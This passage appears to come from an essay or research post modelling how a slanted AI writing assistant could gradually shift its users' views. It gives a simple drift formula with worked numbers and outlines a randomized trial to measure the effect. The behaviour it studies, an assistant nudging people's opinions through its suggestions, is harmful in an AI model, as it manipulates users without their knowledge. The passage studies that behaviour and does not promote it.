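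Friends, news and feeds can also move the person in the opposite direction. If they do so by c each month, the limit becomes (d − c) ÷ (1 − r). With d = 0.03, c = 0.02 and r = 0.9, the limit falls from 0.30 to 0.10 SD. Convergence matters here because these sources counteract the assistant less if the people behind them use the same assistant. A colleague's email and a newspaper column could then repeat its slant.

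Researchers could measure most of this in a single trial. They could give volunteers either a neutral or a slanted writing assistant for a year and ask them every month about their views and what else they had read. Halfway through, they could remove the slant for a random half of the slanted group. How quickly that half's views returned to normal would show how much of the effect persists, and the monthly changes in the other half would show whether the effect weakens with repetition. Researchers would have to tell participants in advance that they might see slanted suggestions, but knowing this did not reduce the effect in Williams-Ceci and colleagues' experiment.
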